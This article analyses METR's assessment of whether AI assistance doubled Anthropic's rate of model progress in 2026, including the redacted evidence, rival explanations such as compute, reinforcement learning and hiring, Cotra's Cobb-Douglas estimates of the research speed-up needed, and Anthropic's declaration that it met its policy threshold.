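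METR's judgment that progress had doubled relied on more than the AECI. Readers can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

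The redacted evidence was also inconclusive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. The public figures support a speed-up anywhere from slight to threefold, so narrowing it to "about twice" means trusting METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

### Looking for the cause

Besides help from AI, the obvious explanation for the speed-up is faster growth in training compute, which METR could check against internal records. Lorica reports that METR confidently ruled this out. dprkay points out that the finding may apply only to the slope. Even if Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before, part of Mythos Preview's lead could still come from its larger size.

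nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by about the same factor. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding agents with that speed-up because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

Any gain from scaling up reinforcement learning should fade once that training takes up most of the compute budget, while help from AI should increase as the models get better.

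The explanations also predict different results at other companies. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time once it had similar tools. There is some sign of this, since GPT-6 Astra scored at least 2.8 points above the trend line for reasoning models before Claude Fable 5.2 set the public record of 174. But OpenAI had also begun to improve its base models much faster in February 2026, which may explain its higher scores instead.

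METR had seen internal data on reinforcement learning and on how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it could test nostalgebraist's idea better than outsiders could. It thought much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI. By October 2026, however, it thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

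Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring during the baseline period, so new staff can explain a steeper slope only if their numbers or their effect grew faster than before. Another researcher favored a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

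AI could plausibly have caused the speed-up by letting researchers test more ideas. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they tried far more ideas once AI could do the setup. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work.

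METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its review of the February risk report had already cited research showing that people answer such questions poorly. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may also still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

The amount of code a company produces is less subjective, but converting it into research speed is difficult. Kwa tried to use Anthropic's code output to estimate how much faster its researchers work, while noting that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If programmers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. A much larger increase would mean that the other work had also sped up, or that each piece of code now gets less thought. One commenter described a version of this at work,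 where their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

METR's conclusion seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in April that people, not AI, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Both can be true if the cause changed during the year. But for the AECI to keep rising in a straight line, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the contribution of the earlier causes shrank. dprkay has a more natural account, in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. A dozen months of noisy scores aren't enough to distinguish this from a constant slope.

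### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra instead asks how much help from AI it would take to double the pace of progress. She works for METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her argument has three steps.

AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If algorithms used to supply a fraction s of all progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for s is 54%, which gives a factor of 2.85. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

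The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = labour^λ × experiment compute^(1 − λ)

If labour and compute are equally important, λ is 0.5 and, with compute fixed, output grows as the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as productive would then take four to nine times as much labour.

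The last step accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. For example, if the next improvement takes 20% more research output to find, labour has to rise by 44%, because 1.2 squared is 1.44. A sevenfold gain would then have to become tenfold. Cotra's rough estimate for the end of 2026 is about ten.

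"Labour" here means the speed at which researchers work. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person.

The result depends heavily on λ. The table gives the labour gain needed to double overall progress, (1 + 1/s)^(1/λ), before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

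| Share of earlier progress due to algorithms | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 33× | 8.1× | 4.5× |
| 75% | 17× | 5.4× | 3.4× |
| 100% | 10× | 4× | 2.7× |

In April, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or roughly a 40-fold gain. If algorithms account for 54% of progress, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.28. Anthropic's estimate therefore differs from Cotra's mainly because the two disagree about how much research depends on compute.

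Greenblatt made the same kind of conversion and found that a fourfold labour gain would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives the same answer if λ is 0.5 and algorithms account for 75% of progress. Algorithmic research then goes √4 = 2 times as fast, and overall progress goes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 = 1.75 times as fast. With the lower λ implied by Anthropic's estimate and an algorithmic share of 54%, the same fourfold gain makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

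If Greenblatt is right, the productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in April was already enough to bring progress close to the threshold, but if Anthropic is right, even the twelvefold gain reported in October gives a speed-up of only about 1.6. Nobody outside the company can measure λ, because outsiders lack data on how results change with extra researchers and with extra chips.

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the polls. The agreement is weak support, because the polls were informal and other reasonable assumptions would have produced an estimate of 4 or 30.

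The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, beyond some point faster researchers wait longer for results. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from more labour rules out the strictest versions of this view, since compute has not stopped the speed-up so far. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later.

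Davidson's inference works only if AI caused the speed-up. He says that people who doubt AI's role should conclude instead that research effort yields more progress than they thought. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up researchers, who would build still better models sooner. Her naive extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. The process can keep accelerating without more compute only if better models add a lot of research labour, that labour produces useful research even when compute is limited, and the research keeps producing better models as ideas get harder to find. Davidson has become much more confident in the first of these conditions but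 only slightly more confident in the second, and he thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

### A decision based on expected progress

The observed figures don't show whether Anthropic had already met its threshold in early November, as Cotra believed, or might meet it soon, as the company told prospective investors. METR's best estimate of the speed-up is about two, which is the threshold, but the plausible range extends well above and below it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. That would be enough only if the policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling rather than to explain all of it.

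The ratio also depends on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period, so the policy's baseline would give a lower ratio for the same recent progress.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was a reasonable use of an early-warning rule. A doubled slope takes months to confirm, and if AI's help is compounding, a company that waits for confirmation could be several models further along by then. But the decision now depends on a forecast that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders can check even less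 than they could in April, when the company reported the slope ratios.
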